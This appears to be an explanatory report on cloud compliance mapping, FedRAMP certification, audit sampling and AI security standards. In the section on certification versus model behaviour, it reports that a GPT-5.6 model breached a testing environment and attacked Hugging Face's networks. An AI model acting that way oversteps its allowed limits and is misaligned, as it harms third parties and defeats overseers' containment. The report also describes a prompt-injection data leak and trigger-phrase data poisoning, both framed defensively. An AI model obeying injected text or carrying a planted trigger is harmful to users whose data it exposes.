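# How cloud providers map AI security controls to government and industry rules, and how auditors check the mapping

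## Controls, audits and who secures what when a cloud runs an AI model

Cloud providers rent out computing from their own data centres. Governments, banks and many other customers buy only from providers that meet certain security rules, which differ by customer and country. A provider runs one set of internal safeguards for all of them and keeps a mapping (also called a crosswalk), a record of which safeguards meet which outside requirements and how closely. Independent auditors then test the safeguards and check the mapping.

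Providers now run AI models in the same data centres under much the same arrangements. These models involve more companies and can cause harm even without a security breach.

Consider an office in the US Department of Agriculture that wants a chatbot to search the web and answer staff questions. Since November 2026 it can use Perplexity. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reported that the company's Enterprise and API Platform had gained a certification that opens it to that department and to the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency. The certification comes from FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which reviews cloud services for US agencies. At least four parties have a hand in each answer the office receives:

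- The data centre operator owns the buildings and machines. AWS Marketplace, Amazon's software shop, lists a Perplexity product as deployed on Amazon's cloud, though the government version may run elsewhere.
- The model developer trains the language model that writes the answer. Perplexity has a model of its own, Sonar, but its government bundle also included OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, according to CIOL's *Perplexity Secures Government-Wide Contract to Deliver Enterprise AI*.
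- The application maker, here Perplexity, builds the accounts, the search and the screen, and passes each question to a model.
- The customer, here the office, decides who gets an account and what staff may type into it.

One company can fill several of these roles. Google owns data centres, trains Gemini and sells a government chatbot built on it. FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use* reported in 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic, which lacked FedRAMP approval of their own, had typically reached agencies through cloud companies the government had already reviewed.

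### What an auditor checks

A control is a specific technical or organisational safeguard that someone can check. For example, FedRAMP's *Identification and Authentication* includes control IA-02(01): "Implement multi-factor authentication for access to privileged accounts." A privileged account has unusual powers, such as a Perplexity engineer's account that can open stored conversations. The control requires the engineer to provide a second proof of identity besides a password, and FedRAMP's guidance adds that the proof must resist phishing. A written policy on who may hold such an account is also a control.

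IA-02(01) comes from SP 800-53, a control catalogue published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Organisations select controls from this catalogue. NIST's *Key Concepts and Terms Used in OSCAL*, a guide to a machine-readable format for controls, describes how the work is divided. Framework authors write the requirements, system owners implement them, and assessors check the implementation against the requirements.

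A baseline is the part of the control catalogue that a scheme requires at a given level of risk. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) defines three security baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. An agency chooses among them by rating the harm it would suffer if its information lost confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the highest of the three ratings determines the baseline. If a leak of the office's questions would do moderate harm, but a garbled answer or a day without the chatbot would do little, the system is rated moderate. The agency can then tailor the baseline. For a whole class of systems, it can use an overlay, a ready-made adjustment that adds, removes or specifies controls.

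FedRAMP long used the same three levels, but its Consolidated Rules for 2026 replaced them with four classes. *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that Classes B, C and D correspond to the old low, moderate and high levels, while Class A is a new entry class for providers that plan to go further. Perplexity holds Class C. The program also now calls its own decision "certification" instead of "authorization", because people confused it with the authorization to operate, a separate approval that agencies issue.

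An assessor is an independent auditor who checks whether the controls exist and work. Under FedRAMP, the cloud provider chooses and pays the assessor, which is an obvious weakness. FedRAMP tells assessors to "keep enough distance to challenge the provider's claims" and to report disagreements plainly. FedRAMP's *The Shared Responsibility Model* lists the assessor's two tasks separately: verifying that the provider's documents meet the rules, and validating that the service runs as the documents describe. For the engineers' login, that means reading the policy and then checking the actual login settings, often for a sample of accounts.

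A FedRAMP certificate gives agencies consistent information for making their own decisions. FedRAMP states that it does not judge whether the service is safe enough. The Agriculture office still has to read the certification package, decide whether the service suits the information it plans to enter, and authorise its own information system, which includes the chatbot as one outside part. FedRAMP warns agencies never to authorise the cloud service alone.

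An audit covers only the systems, services and components in its scope. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to include everything likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. FedRAMP (2026) defines federal customer data as whatever an agency or its users upload, store or otherwise supply to the service. This includes the office's questions and attached files. An app that the office installs and runs on its own machines can be outside the scope.

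A certificate may cover only some versions and features of a product, so an agency needs to check more than whether "ChatGPT" has one. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, the certified web version of ChatGPT offers only the plain chat mode, and its search uses stored copies of web pages instead of the live web. Outside software that calls the models must use a separate government address. Perplexity, by contrast, has live web search inside its certified environment.

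Some uses need no certification. FedRAMP treats a public chatbot like a search engine as long as agency staff enter only public or non-sensitive information. But a coding assistant from the chatbot's provider needs certification once it reads a private code repository whose contents the agency must protect.

### Shared responsibility and inheritance

Shared responsibility is the division of controls among the cloud provider, the model developer and the customer. For login, Perplexity must secure its own engineers' accounts, but the office must usually set up login for its own staff and close the account of anyone who leaves. Providers describe the customer's share in a document that FedRAMP now calls the Secure Configuration Guide, which replaces the older customer responsibility matrix, according to FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026).

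Inheritance means relying on a control that an underlying provider operates and has already had assessed. Procore's *Shared Responsibility Model* gives an example from outside AI. Procore sells software to government customers, runs it on AWS GovCloud, and inherits the infrastructure controls from Amazon. A chatbot maker can do the same with guards, door locks and disk disposal at the data centre, so its own assessor doesn't need to visit the building. Often only part of a control is inherited, which NIST's glossary entry on *control inheritance* allows for. An application maker that relies on Amazon's guards to keep strangers away from the server, for example, still has to control access to its own software.

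AI strains this division because one failure can involve every party. *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives an example. An attacker types text that tricks a customer-service chatbot into ignoring its instructions (a prompt injection), and the chatbot reveals personal data from a connected database. CoSAI holds the model developer accountable for the model's susceptibility to such tricks and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud provider is responsible for the isolation that limits the damage. The application maker should have checked the input and blocked the chatbot's access to the personal data, and the organisation that deployed it should have classified the data and decided what the chatbot could reach.

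Under CoSAI's principle, each component has exactly one accountable party, so it is clear who must repair what. The principle does not determine who compensates the people whose data leaked, because four parties are each accountable for a different part of the same event.

The list of roles isn't settled either. CoSAI lists eight, while the *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) from the Cloud Security Alliance, another industry body, lists five. One of the five is the "orchestrated service provider", which stands between the model developer and the application maker and supplies the platform on which models run. Anyone comparing two such documents first has to work out whether "provider" means the same company in both.

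### Model weights

Training a language model produces the model weights, a very large collection of numbers that determine how the model turns a question into an answer. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's permission.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and its developer usually keeps the weights secret. Customers use such a model as a service. The office sends its question to a machine that holds the weights and receives only the answer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, so the office could run it in cloud space it rents, without sending its questions to any model developer.

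That choice changes who is responsible for what. When a customer brings its own model to rented infrastructure, the customer secures the model, the data and the application, and Microsoft secures only the infrastructure. With a finished product such as Microsoft's Copilot assistants, the customer manages little beyond its users, their access and its data. An office that downloads a model to gain control over its data therefore takes on work that a vendor would otherwise do, including making sure that nobody has altered its copy.

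### Three different things a rule may ask for

A rule about AI in the cloud may cover the security of the service that holds customer data, the protection of the model from theft or tampering, or the model's behaviour, meaning whether it refuses dangerous requests, follows its instructions and gives sound answers. People call all three "AI security", but success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

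A service can be certified while questions about its models' behaviour remain open. The clearest case is OpenAI's release of its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) reported that the models went to the public on 9 July and to federal customers a day later, under the certification that ChatGPT Enterprise already held. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was among the OpenAI models that carried out an automated attack on the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after a breach from a testing environment. The attack did not begin in the government service and does not show that agency data was at risk there. But the certificate applies to the service and does not assess how GPT-5.6 behaves, so OpenAI could offer the new models under it a day after their public release.

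A service can also expose customer data even when the model is well protected. Suppose a developer keeps its weights on a few closely watched machines, but the application maker leaves a log of users' conversations in an unlocked storage folder. The weights are safe, but outsiders can read the conversations. The reverse can also happen, because FedRAMP bases its scope on customer data. An audit may therefore exclude a copy of the weights on a research cluster that never handles customer data and cannot affect it. FedRAMP's criteria for prioritizing chatbots did mention models, but to protect customers. They required that model information derived from training on customer data stay in the customer's environment unless the customer agreed otherwise (FedRAMP, 2025).

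A model that behaves safely can still be stolen. Some of a hosted model's safeguards are outside its weights. Microsoft describes safety systems on its platform that filter harmful instructions and harmful output. Someone who steals the weights gets the model without those filters, and can also retrain it to remove the refusals it learned. The hosted model's test results would therefore be poor evidence of how the stolen copy behaves.

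### What happens when someone breaks the rule

The documents that providers map to one another look alike, with numbered requirements in long tables. They differ in what follows from a breach.

A company commits a crime if it gives the US government false statements about its cloud service, and FedRAMP refers any sign of this to the Department of Justice. Courts also enforce ordinary duties to customers. In a case CoSAI describes, an airline's chatbot misstated its bereavement policy, the airline refused to honour the answer, and a Canadian court made it pay the customer $812.02.

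Government guidance carries no penalty unless a law adds one. For example, a statute and White House budget office policy require federal agencies to apply a minimum set of controls from NIST's catalogue. NIST cannot require private companies to use the catalogue, though they may choose to.

A company that departs from a voluntary standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI systems, breaks no law, but it may lose its certificate and the customers who require one. FedRAMP is also voluntary, but agencies may use only certified services wherever the program applies, so a provider that wants their business has little choice but to join. The program's only powers are to request corrections and revoke certificates. In July 2026 it sent a test message to providers' security contacts. After several reminders, FedRAMP (2026) listed the providers that still had not replied as pending revocation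 and gave them until 4 August to provide a plan for fixing the problem.

When one party breaches a contract, only the other party can seek a remedy. For example, an agency and a provider may agree on monthly security reports where FedRAMP asks for quarterly ones. If the provider then delivers them quarterly, the agency can complain or cancel, but the provider keeps its FedRAMP certificate. But the parties cannot use a contract to exempt themselves from FedRAMP's rules. If an agency demanded that it alone receive the reports and the provider agreed, FedRAMP would revoke the certificate and refer the matter to the agency's inspector general.

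An internal policy binds only the company's own people. Suppose Perplexity had a rule that no more than ten engineers may read stored conversations, and an eleventh read them. A manager could discipline someone, or the company could raise the limit, but no outsider would have a claim. If the company had also written the limit into a contract, the eleventh engineer's access would be a breach of contract. If it had told an assessor that the limit was how it met a control on access, the access would be an audit finding. If the company knew about the access and told the government otherwise, that might be a crime.

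## One set of controls for many rules: cloud compliance before AI, 2011 to 2020

In the 2010s, a cloud company with customers in several countries and industries had to answer much the same security questions many times. The US government launched FedRAMP in 2011. Business customers asked for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a supplier's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Others wanted a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. The Cloud Security Alliance published a catalogue of controls for cloud services, the Cloud Controls Matrix. In 2016 Germany's federal office for information security (BSI) added another catalogue, C5.

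BSI knew how much the schemes overlapped. Its *Cloud Computing Compliance Controls Catalogue (C5)* describes an "informal consensus" among security experts and providers about what a secure cloud needs. BSI wanted to spare providers redundant audits, so it took requirements from existing standards where it could, including ISO/IEC 27001, the Cloud Controls Matrix and the AICPA criteria, and added its own only where necessary. But C5 still had 17 sections with their own numbering, and a provider had to show an auditor how it met every basic requirement.

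### Adobe's common controls

Adobe, which sells design and document software as cloud services, explained its solution in Infosecurity Magazine. Separate projects for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 would repeat much of the same work. Many standards, for example, require a company to remove a departing employee's network access, in slightly different words. Adobe analysed more than 1,000 requirements and reduced them to 200 controls of its own, and its product teams worked to that one list. When a standard changed, or Adobe wanted to sell to a new industry, its compliance staff could look up how many of the new requirements the existing controls already met.

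A common control set also lets teams inherit controls from other parts of their company. Adobe wrote in 2017 that it had built its framework to make this easy.

The framework has since grown to about 4,300 requirements and 315 controls, by Adobe's count. Nearly half of the requirements come from two government schemes, Japan's with 1,160 and Australia's with 880. The SOC criteria account for 40, and the main ISO security standards for 110. These counts probably depend as much on how finely each scheme divides its text as on how much it requires. One control can combine several different duties, so the reduction to 315 does not mean that more than nine-tenths of the requirements were duplicates.

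Other providers did the same. Cisco (2022) released a similar framework to the public and called the approach "build-once-use-many". *Bridging Global Frameworks* (Sonkar, 2025) describes a later version that also covers newer European laws.

Adobe (2020) published a version of its mapping table, in which each row lists one control and the clauses in other schemes that it helps to meet. In the row on departing staff, Adobe commits to documenting the access that a person no longer needs, telling management and revoking the access. The table maps this control to seven clauses from the annex of ISO/IEC 27001, six FedRAMP items, three clauses from the payment card industry's standard and three from C5, among others.

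The table gives only clause numbers. Five of the seven ISO clauses also appear in the row on granting access to staff. A reader can't tell whether either control is enough to meet one of those clauses, whether both are needed, or whether even both fall short. Adobe seems to have addressed this since. According to myctrl.tools' *Adobe CCF v5*, an unofficial guide, the company now publishes its mappings in a format that states the relationship between each control and the requirement it maps to.

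### How to map a requirement

Providers had been mapping controls for years before NIST published a general method in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024). The paper criticises mappings that record only that two items are related, because users still have to read both originals to find out how they are related. Its method begins with a short note on who will use the mapping and why.

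Suppose a provider has Adobe's control on departing staff and wants to know how far it meets a NIST rule on telling account managers about staff changes. The rule applies to companies and other outside organisations that hold sensitive government information. Ross and Pillitteri (2024), in *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, set out how to check it. The mapping takes five steps:

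1. Split both texts into single statements that an assessor can find true or false. Adobe's control contains three: when someone leaves, the company documents the unneeded access, tells management, and revokes the access. The NIST rule also yields three: the company has set a time limit for notices, account managers get notice within that limit when a user leaves, and they get it when a user transfers to another job. NIST leaves the length of the time limit for the organisation to fill in. FedRAMP used to fill in most such blanks itself, until its 2026 rules.

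2. Choose the relationship. Two requirements are equal if they demand the same things. A is a subset of B if B demands everything that A does and more, and a superset if A is the one that demands more. They intersect if they share something and each also has something of its own. Otherwise they have no relationship. Here both texts call for a notice when someone leaves, and each contains other duties, so they intersect.

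3. Give the reason. Scarfone and colleagues distinguish similarity of wording, of meaning and of result. They compare two NIST items on managing identities that are almost identical, except that one has "users" where the other has "individuals". By wording, the items only intersect. By meaning, they are equal if both documents use those words for the same people. In the staff example the match is one of meaning, and it holds only if the "management" that Adobe's control mentions includes the people who manage accounts. The mapper should write this down, because another expert may disagree.

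4. Record what is left over. Adobe's control has no time limit and does not mention transfers. Those are gaps, and the provider must either find another control that covers them or change this one. Scarfone and colleagues also recommend comparing the texts in the opposite direction. Revoking access is surplus to the rule on notices, for example, but it may answer a different NIST rule.

5. Attach evidence to each matching statement. Dated messages to account managers about departures would serve for both texts. A log of closed accounts would prove that the provider revokes access, but would not help with the rule on notices. This step goes beyond the NIST method, which ends with the relationship and its reason, but an assessor will need the evidence.

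Scarfone and colleagues advise mapping a representative sample first and asking other experts to review it, which reduces the effect of one person's bias. They also warn against mapping everything at the finest level of detail, because mapping a document with 1,000 low-level items could take far more time than the result is worth.

### Mappings that software can read

A spreadsheet of clause numbers goes out of date whenever a standard changes. BSI finished a thorough revision of C5 in January 2020 and recommended it for audit periods ending on or after 15 February 2021, according to its *Current Version C5:2020*. Labels also changed. Encryption of data in transit was KRY-02 in the 2016 catalogue but is listed under CRY-02 in Adobe's table of December 2020. Each provider had to find every such reference and decide whether the requirement itself had changed too.

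OSCAL, NIST's machine-readable format for controls, now includes a way to record mappings. NIST's *OSCAL Control Layer* explains that a mapping file can record the two items being mapped, how they relate, how they were compared, any gaps, and a score for the mapper's confidence. Software can then list the gaps between two catalogues or find the links that a revision affects. OSCAL Foundation (2025) gives the example of a company that builds its own control framework and maps it to outside frameworks to show what it covers, as Adobe had done by hand.

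NIST also suggests that an accurate mapping can cut the cost of an assessment, because an assessor can infer results for one standard from evidence gathered for another. That works only if everyone reads the relationships in the same way, and NIST's example shows how easily people could misread one. It compares "Implement TLS", the protocol that encrypts web traffic, with "Implement TLS version 1.2 or above". Under one method, NIST labels the first control a subset of the second because an assessor has fewer things to check. Under another, NIST labels it a superset because four versions of TLS would satisfy it and only two would satisfy the second.

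Both labels are defensible, but a provider that runs TLS 1.0 meets the first control and fails the second. A program that treats every "superset" control as also satisfying the other would pass that provider on both. The safest convention for compliance is to compare what the controls require. Under that convention, "Implement TLS" is the subset, and meeting it does not show that the provider meets the stricter control.

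### Which mappings can be chained

Providers often have a mapping from A to B and another from B to C, but none from A to C. It is tempting to join them. Suppose three schemes contain these requirements:

- A requires a company to tell managers when someone leaves (1) and to revoke that person's access (2).
- B requires it to revoke a leaver's access (2) and to review all accounts every quarter (3).
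- C requires it to review all accounts every quarter (3) and to keep a log of every change to an account (4).

In set notation, A = {1, 2}, B = {2, 3} and C = {3, 4}. A and B share item 2, and B and C share item 3, so "intersects" is correct for both mappings. But A and C share nothing, so a provider that meets A in full may have done no work towards C. A reader could not tell this from a table that showed only that A is related to B, and B to C.

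A chain does hold if requirement A includes all of B's demands and B includes all of C's. A provider that meets A then also meets C. The following table compares the requirements' demands and assumes that each requirement has at least one.

| A compared with B | B compared with C | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Any relationship | The same relationship as between B and C |
| Any relationship | Equal | The same relationship as between A and B |
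| Subset | Subset | A is a subset of C |
| Superset | Superset | A is a superset of C |
| Superset | Subset or intersects | They share something |
| Intersects | Subset | They share something |
| Subset | None | They share nothing |
| None | Superset | They share nothing |
| Any other combination | | They may or may not share something |

If every link in a chain from A to C is "equal" or "superset", a provider that already meets A also meets C in full. No other chain guarantees this. Where A and C merely overlap, the provider still has to find out what they share, because the labels don't show it.

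NIST's online catalogue of mappings has a tool that links two documents through a third. *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Keller, Quinn and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Requirement 3.4.1 in NIST's rules for outside organisations is related to control CM-8 in SP 800-53, which is related to four items in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. An analyst can start with those four instead of searching the whole framework. But NIST is more cautious about these connections than logic requires. Keller and colleagues say the results are neither verified nor authoritative, and that even if the tool reports two items as "equal", implementing one does not imply compliance with the other.

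That caution is justified because different people may have made the two mappings for different purposes, one by comparing words and the other by comparing results. The items can also be at very different levels of detail. Keller and colleagues mention a broad outcome on managing identities and credentials, and a narrow control on logging in to a cryptographic module, which is only one of the outcome's many parts. Paragraphs of English also lack the exact boundaries of sets of numbered demands, so a small disagreement at each link can add up over a long chain.

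Software can follow a chain of mappings from the EU's AI Act through the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 to SP 800-53, but if both links are "intersects", the Act and the NIST controls at the two ends may have nothing in common. Some advocates of OSCAL are less careful about this. An article on DZone, a website for software developers, presents "transitive chains" as a feature of the format and uses this chain as its example.

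### How an assessor tests a control

An assessor has three basic methods, which Ross and Pillitteri call examine, interview and test. The assessor examines documents, records and settings, and interviews the people who run or use the control. To test the control, the assessor operates it under set conditions and compares the actual result with the expected one.

They illustrate this with a rule on privileged accounts, which breaks down into three statements: the organisation has decided who may have such accounts, only those people have them, and they use an ordinary account for ordinary work. An assessor could check the first statement by examining the access policy, and the second by comparing the policy with the list of actual accounts. Interviews with administrators can help with the third, because people may read email from a privileged account even when the policy forbids it. The assessor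 could then log in to an ordinary account and try to change a security setting, to see whether the system refuses.

The assessor marks each statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". The second finding means that there may be a defect or that the assessor could not get enough information to decide. The guide does not set the number of methods to use or documents to examine, and the customer decides how deep and broad the assessment should be, so two assessors can follow the guide correctly and do very different amounts of work.

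A SOC 2 Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. C5 has the same two types. BSI's *C5 introduction* explains that auditors check whether a provider meets the criteria at the time of the investigation and, in some engagements, whether it also met them in the past. For the control on departing staff, a Type I auditor can read the procedure and confirm that it is in place, but a Type II auditor has to find out what happened to the accounts of people who left during the period.

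If hundreds of people left, the auditor will usually check a sample. Suppose the provider fails to close the account in 5% of cases, and the auditor picks 25 departures at random. Each has a 95% chance of looking fine. The chance that all 25 do is:

0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28

So the auditor has a 28% chance of finding no failures, even though the provider leaves one account in twenty open. If a control fails with probability *p*, the chance that a sample of *n* cases contains no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor in this example would have to check 59 departures to bring that chance below 5%. Finding no failures in a sample of 25 rules out only failure rates above about 11%, at the usual 95% confidence.

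The formula assumes a very large number of departures. If exactly 200 people left and ten accounts stayed open, the chance of a clean sample falls slightly, to about 25%. It also assumes that the auditor draws at random from a complete list. If the provider's list of leavers omits contractors, and nobody closes contractors' accounts, no sample from that list, however large, will reveal the problem.

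For some controls, a computer can check every case instead of a sample. For example, it can compare every departure in the personnel system with every open account. Adobe wrote in Infosecurity Magazine that it had begun to automate its audits and hoped eventually to automate them completely. But these checks still depend on complete lists, and a program can't judge whether the people who manage accounts understand their job.

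### Attestation and certification

SOC 2 and C5 audits end in an attestation, an auditor's signed opinion in a report that describes the controls. In a Type II report, the auditor also lists the tests and any exceptions. A bank may learn from it that three of 25 former employees kept their access, and decide that this is tolerable in a photo-editing service but not in one that stores its payment records. BSI expects customers to evaluate the reports in their own risk analysis. C5 also requires providers to disclose some facts, such as where they store data and which courts have jurisdiction, but sets no pass mark for them, so customers have to decide whether the answers suit them.

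Under ISO/IEC 27001, an independent certification body decides whether an organisation's system for managing security meets the standard, and issues a certificate that states the scope. The certificate does not list the auditor's tests or any minor failures found, which need not prevent certification if the organisation has an acceptable plan to correct them. Certificates are easier to compare than long reports, but a customer learns less from them. FedRAMP combines the two approaches by making a formal decision and giving agencies the material behind it.

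The same testing can support several results. Microsoft's *Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalog (C5)* lists one report for Azure and other services that covers SOC 2 Type II, C5 and STAR, the Cloud Security Alliance's assurance programme. A common control set saves the most effort through this reuse of tests. An auditor who has checked 25 departures for SOC 2 doesn't need to check another 25 for C5, provided both schemes require the same thing of the control and cover the same period.

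### Who checks the mapping

A control can work as described even if its mapping to a rule is wrong. Suppose a provider tells account managers about every departure within an hour, and an auditor confirms it. The provider's mapping lists this control as equal to the NIST rule on notices, but that is wrong because the rule also covers transfers. More testing of the control will not uncover the error, because the control does not cover transfers.

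The schemes all check one kind of mapping, the link between a provider's controls and the scheme's own requirements:

- In a SOC 2 audit, the opinion on design covers whether the controls would meet the AICPA criteria if they worked as described.
- A C5 auditor likewise reports on whether the design of the controls is appropriate and whether they are effective. BSI lets providers document much of C5 by matching their existing safeguards to its requirements, and the auditor then has to judge the match.
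- ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to compare its controls with the list in the standard's annex and to justify what it includes and leaves out. The certification auditor reviews that document.
- FedRAMP's assessors traditionally worked from the SP 800-53 controls themselves, so a provider's internal list could not replace them.
- For the Cloud Controls Matrix it depends on the level of STAR. At the first level providers assess themselves, and no outsider has to check their answers. At the second an independent auditor does.

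These audits don't normally check how one outside scheme maps to another. SOC 2 reports often include a table that maps the controls to other standards, but usually in a section that the auditor's opinion doesn't cover. A provider can ask the auditor to extend the opinion to another standard, as Microsoft did with C5. The auditor then tests the controls directly against that standard and doesn't need to rely on the table.

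Publishers of mappings do not fill this gap. BSI's *Cross-reference table C5 to International Standards* (2016) presents its references as an overview of the standards on which C5 is based, so they show where requirements came from. A provider that meets the original standard may still not meet the C5 requirement, because BSI made some requirements more specific. NIST reviews the format of the mappings that outsiders submit to its catalogue. But Keller and colleagues explain that it validates their content only if NIST owns both of the mapped documents, and NIST does not guarantee or endorse any of the mappings.

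If Adobe wrongly decided that one of its controls met an ISO clause, an ISO auditor could catch the mistake. But Adobe also maps its controls to about 100 items in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which has no NIST certification. A mistake there could remain for years unless a customer read both texts and noticed it.

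## The first AI standards and the providers' own AI security rules, 2021 to 2025

Between 2021 and 2025, governments and standards bodies published the first AI standards and guidelines, which included audit criteria, a risk framework, a management standard, development practices and baseline security requirements. These documents were less alike than rules on staff accounts, which a provider can compare line by line because each describes something a company does to an account. An assessor can test a control against some of the AI documents but not others, so anyone mapping a control to one must know its type.

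Most of these standards and rules cover data poisoning, which makes them easier to compare. In this attack, someone plants material in a model's training data, such as web pages that cause it to recommend a malicious program whenever a user mentions a certain brand. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. Auditors are unlikely to find so few documents by random sampling. If 250 of 100 million pages are poisoned, an auditor who reads 10,000 pages at random has about a 2.5% chance of seeing even one.

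### What type of document each one is

In 2021, Germany's BSI published the *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)*, a set of audit criteria that extends C5, its catalogue for ordinary cloud services. For example, C5 requires providers to manage risks systematically, and AIC4's criterion SR-02 requires them to include attacks specific to AI, according to BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*. Providers can map their controls to AIC4 as they do to C5.

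AIC4 does not explicitly focus on reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily to train chatbots. BSI decided not to update the catalogue while international work on such criteria was changing quickly. In April 2026 BSI reissued C5, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), so AIC4 now extends an old edition of C5. *A5* (2026), by the German security consultancy usd, describes a wider audit framework for AI systems that follows the C5 method and that BSI released as a draft in July 2026.

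NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary and describes outcomes grouped under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. One outcome, Measure 2.7, is that an organisation evaluates and documents the security and resilience of its AI system. A provider can record that a control supports this outcome, but NIST sets no fixed standard for judging whether the control is enough. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) concludes that auditors who need clear boundaries between the areas they assess must supplement the framework.

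There is no certificate for the framework, but Colorado's original AI act recognised it, along with ISO/IEC 42001, as a basis for a legal defence. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) reports that the state repealed and replaced that act in 2026.

In July 2024 NIST added AI 600-1, a profile that applies its AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI. The profile covers 12 risks, including false statements and weak information security, and suggests more than 200 actions. One is red-teaming, in which testers attack the system to see whether it resists prompt injection and data poisoning. An assessor can check whether such a test took place more easily than judge an outcome.

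ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a management-system standard, like ISO/IEC 27001. Its main clauses set requirements for the organisation, such as assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and correcting failures. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. One control requires a documented process for recording where the data in AI systems came from. Each organisation designs its own process, so two certified companies may keep very different records.

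NIST's SP 800-218A (2024) adds AI to an existing list of practices for secure software development, and its tasks are more concrete. One task is for developers to check data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity (too little variety) and tampering before they use it, and to reduce the risks they find. A mapper can split this task into single statements, as with the rule on notices about departing staff. But most of the tasks are for developers of models and software, and a customer that only rents a chatbot can do little about the chatbot's training data.

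The US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies in five countries wrote guidance in April 2024 for organisations that run AI systems developed by someone else. They recommend, for example, keeping a catalogue of trusted data sources to protect against data poisoning. A provider can map its controls to this advice, but the agencies do not specify how much a provider must do to meet it.

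In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a technical specification that April, with 13 principles and 72 items, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. In December it became a full European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Companies may choose whether to follow it.

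Each provision contains "shall" for a requirement or "should" for a recommendation, and some contain both. Developers shall document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it. The record should include the web address and the date of each item. A developer could therefore meet the requirement with a general description of its sources and still be unable to tell whether its data included a page later reported as poisoned. A mapping needs to record which word applies, or it will treat a recommendation as a requirement.

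### What Google, Microsoft and Amazon wrote

The large cloud providers wrote their own AI security frameworks over the same years. They publish only part of what they require of their staff, and much of what they publish is advice to customers.

Google introduced its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in June 2023 with six broad aims, such as extending existing security measures to AI. It later added a map of risks and controls that shows whether the model's creator or the application's maker should apply each control. In October 2025 Google extended the framework to AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf, and donated the data behind its risk map to CoSAI.

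The 2022 version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard sets 17 goals for the company's product teams, on matters such as fairness and human oversight. It refers teams to a separate Microsoft policy for security, so someone who wanted to map Microsoft's internal rule on data poisoning would not find it in the standard. Microsoft has also published advice for engineers on threats to machine learning, which discusses poisoning at length but does not show what Microsoft's teams must do.

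Amazon writes its AI security guidance mainly for customers. Its Generative AI Security Scoping Matrix sorts projects into five types, from using a public chatbot to training a model from scratch, and the customer has more to secure with each step.

Standards bodies have also drawn on providers' frameworks. ETSI cites Google's SAIF guide for staff training, threat management and testing, and an Amazon white paper for asset protection and monitoring. If Google then maps SAIF to the ETSI standard, a close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because ETSI had Google's text when it drafted the standard.

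### One rule on data poisoning, traced to seven documents

Google's risk map includes a control called training data sanitization. Model creators are to detect poisoned or sensitive data in their training and evaluation sets and remove or repair it. The published version of the control is specific enough to map, though Google's internal version may be more detailed. The following table compares it with the closest requirement in each outside document.

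| Document | Closest requirement | Match | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4 | Analyse AI-specific attacks and put suitable safeguards in place | Partial: cleaning the data is one safeguard | The analysis, and safeguards against other attacks |
| AI Risk Management Framework | Evaluate and document the system's security and resilience | Supports the outcome only | The evaluation itself |
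| AI 600-1 | Red-team the system, including for data poisoning | None | The whole test |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Set requirements for data quality and meet them | Partial, if the company's own requirements rule out poisoned data | Every other quality requirement |
| SP 800-218A | Check data for poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before use, and reduce the risks | Partial, but close | Bias, homogeneity and the timing of the check |
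| NSA guidance | Keep a catalogue of trusted data sources | None | The catalogue |
| ETSI standard | Check and sanitise data and inputs, and repeat this when revising the model | Partial, but close | Inputs from users, and the repeat check |

The two sides are not equal in any of the seven matches. For example, AI 600-1 and Google's control both concern data poisoning, but AI 600-1 covers red-teaming, in which people attack a system to see how it behaves, while Google's control covers cleaning the data beforehand. A company can do either without the other, though a search for "data poisoning" would pair them.

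How closely Google's control matches the one in ISO/IEC 42001 depends on each company's data quality requirements. A company whose requirements cover only missing values and duplicate records can meet the ISO control with poisoned data in its training set. Google's control also covers sensitive data, so it goes beyond the SP 800-218A task.

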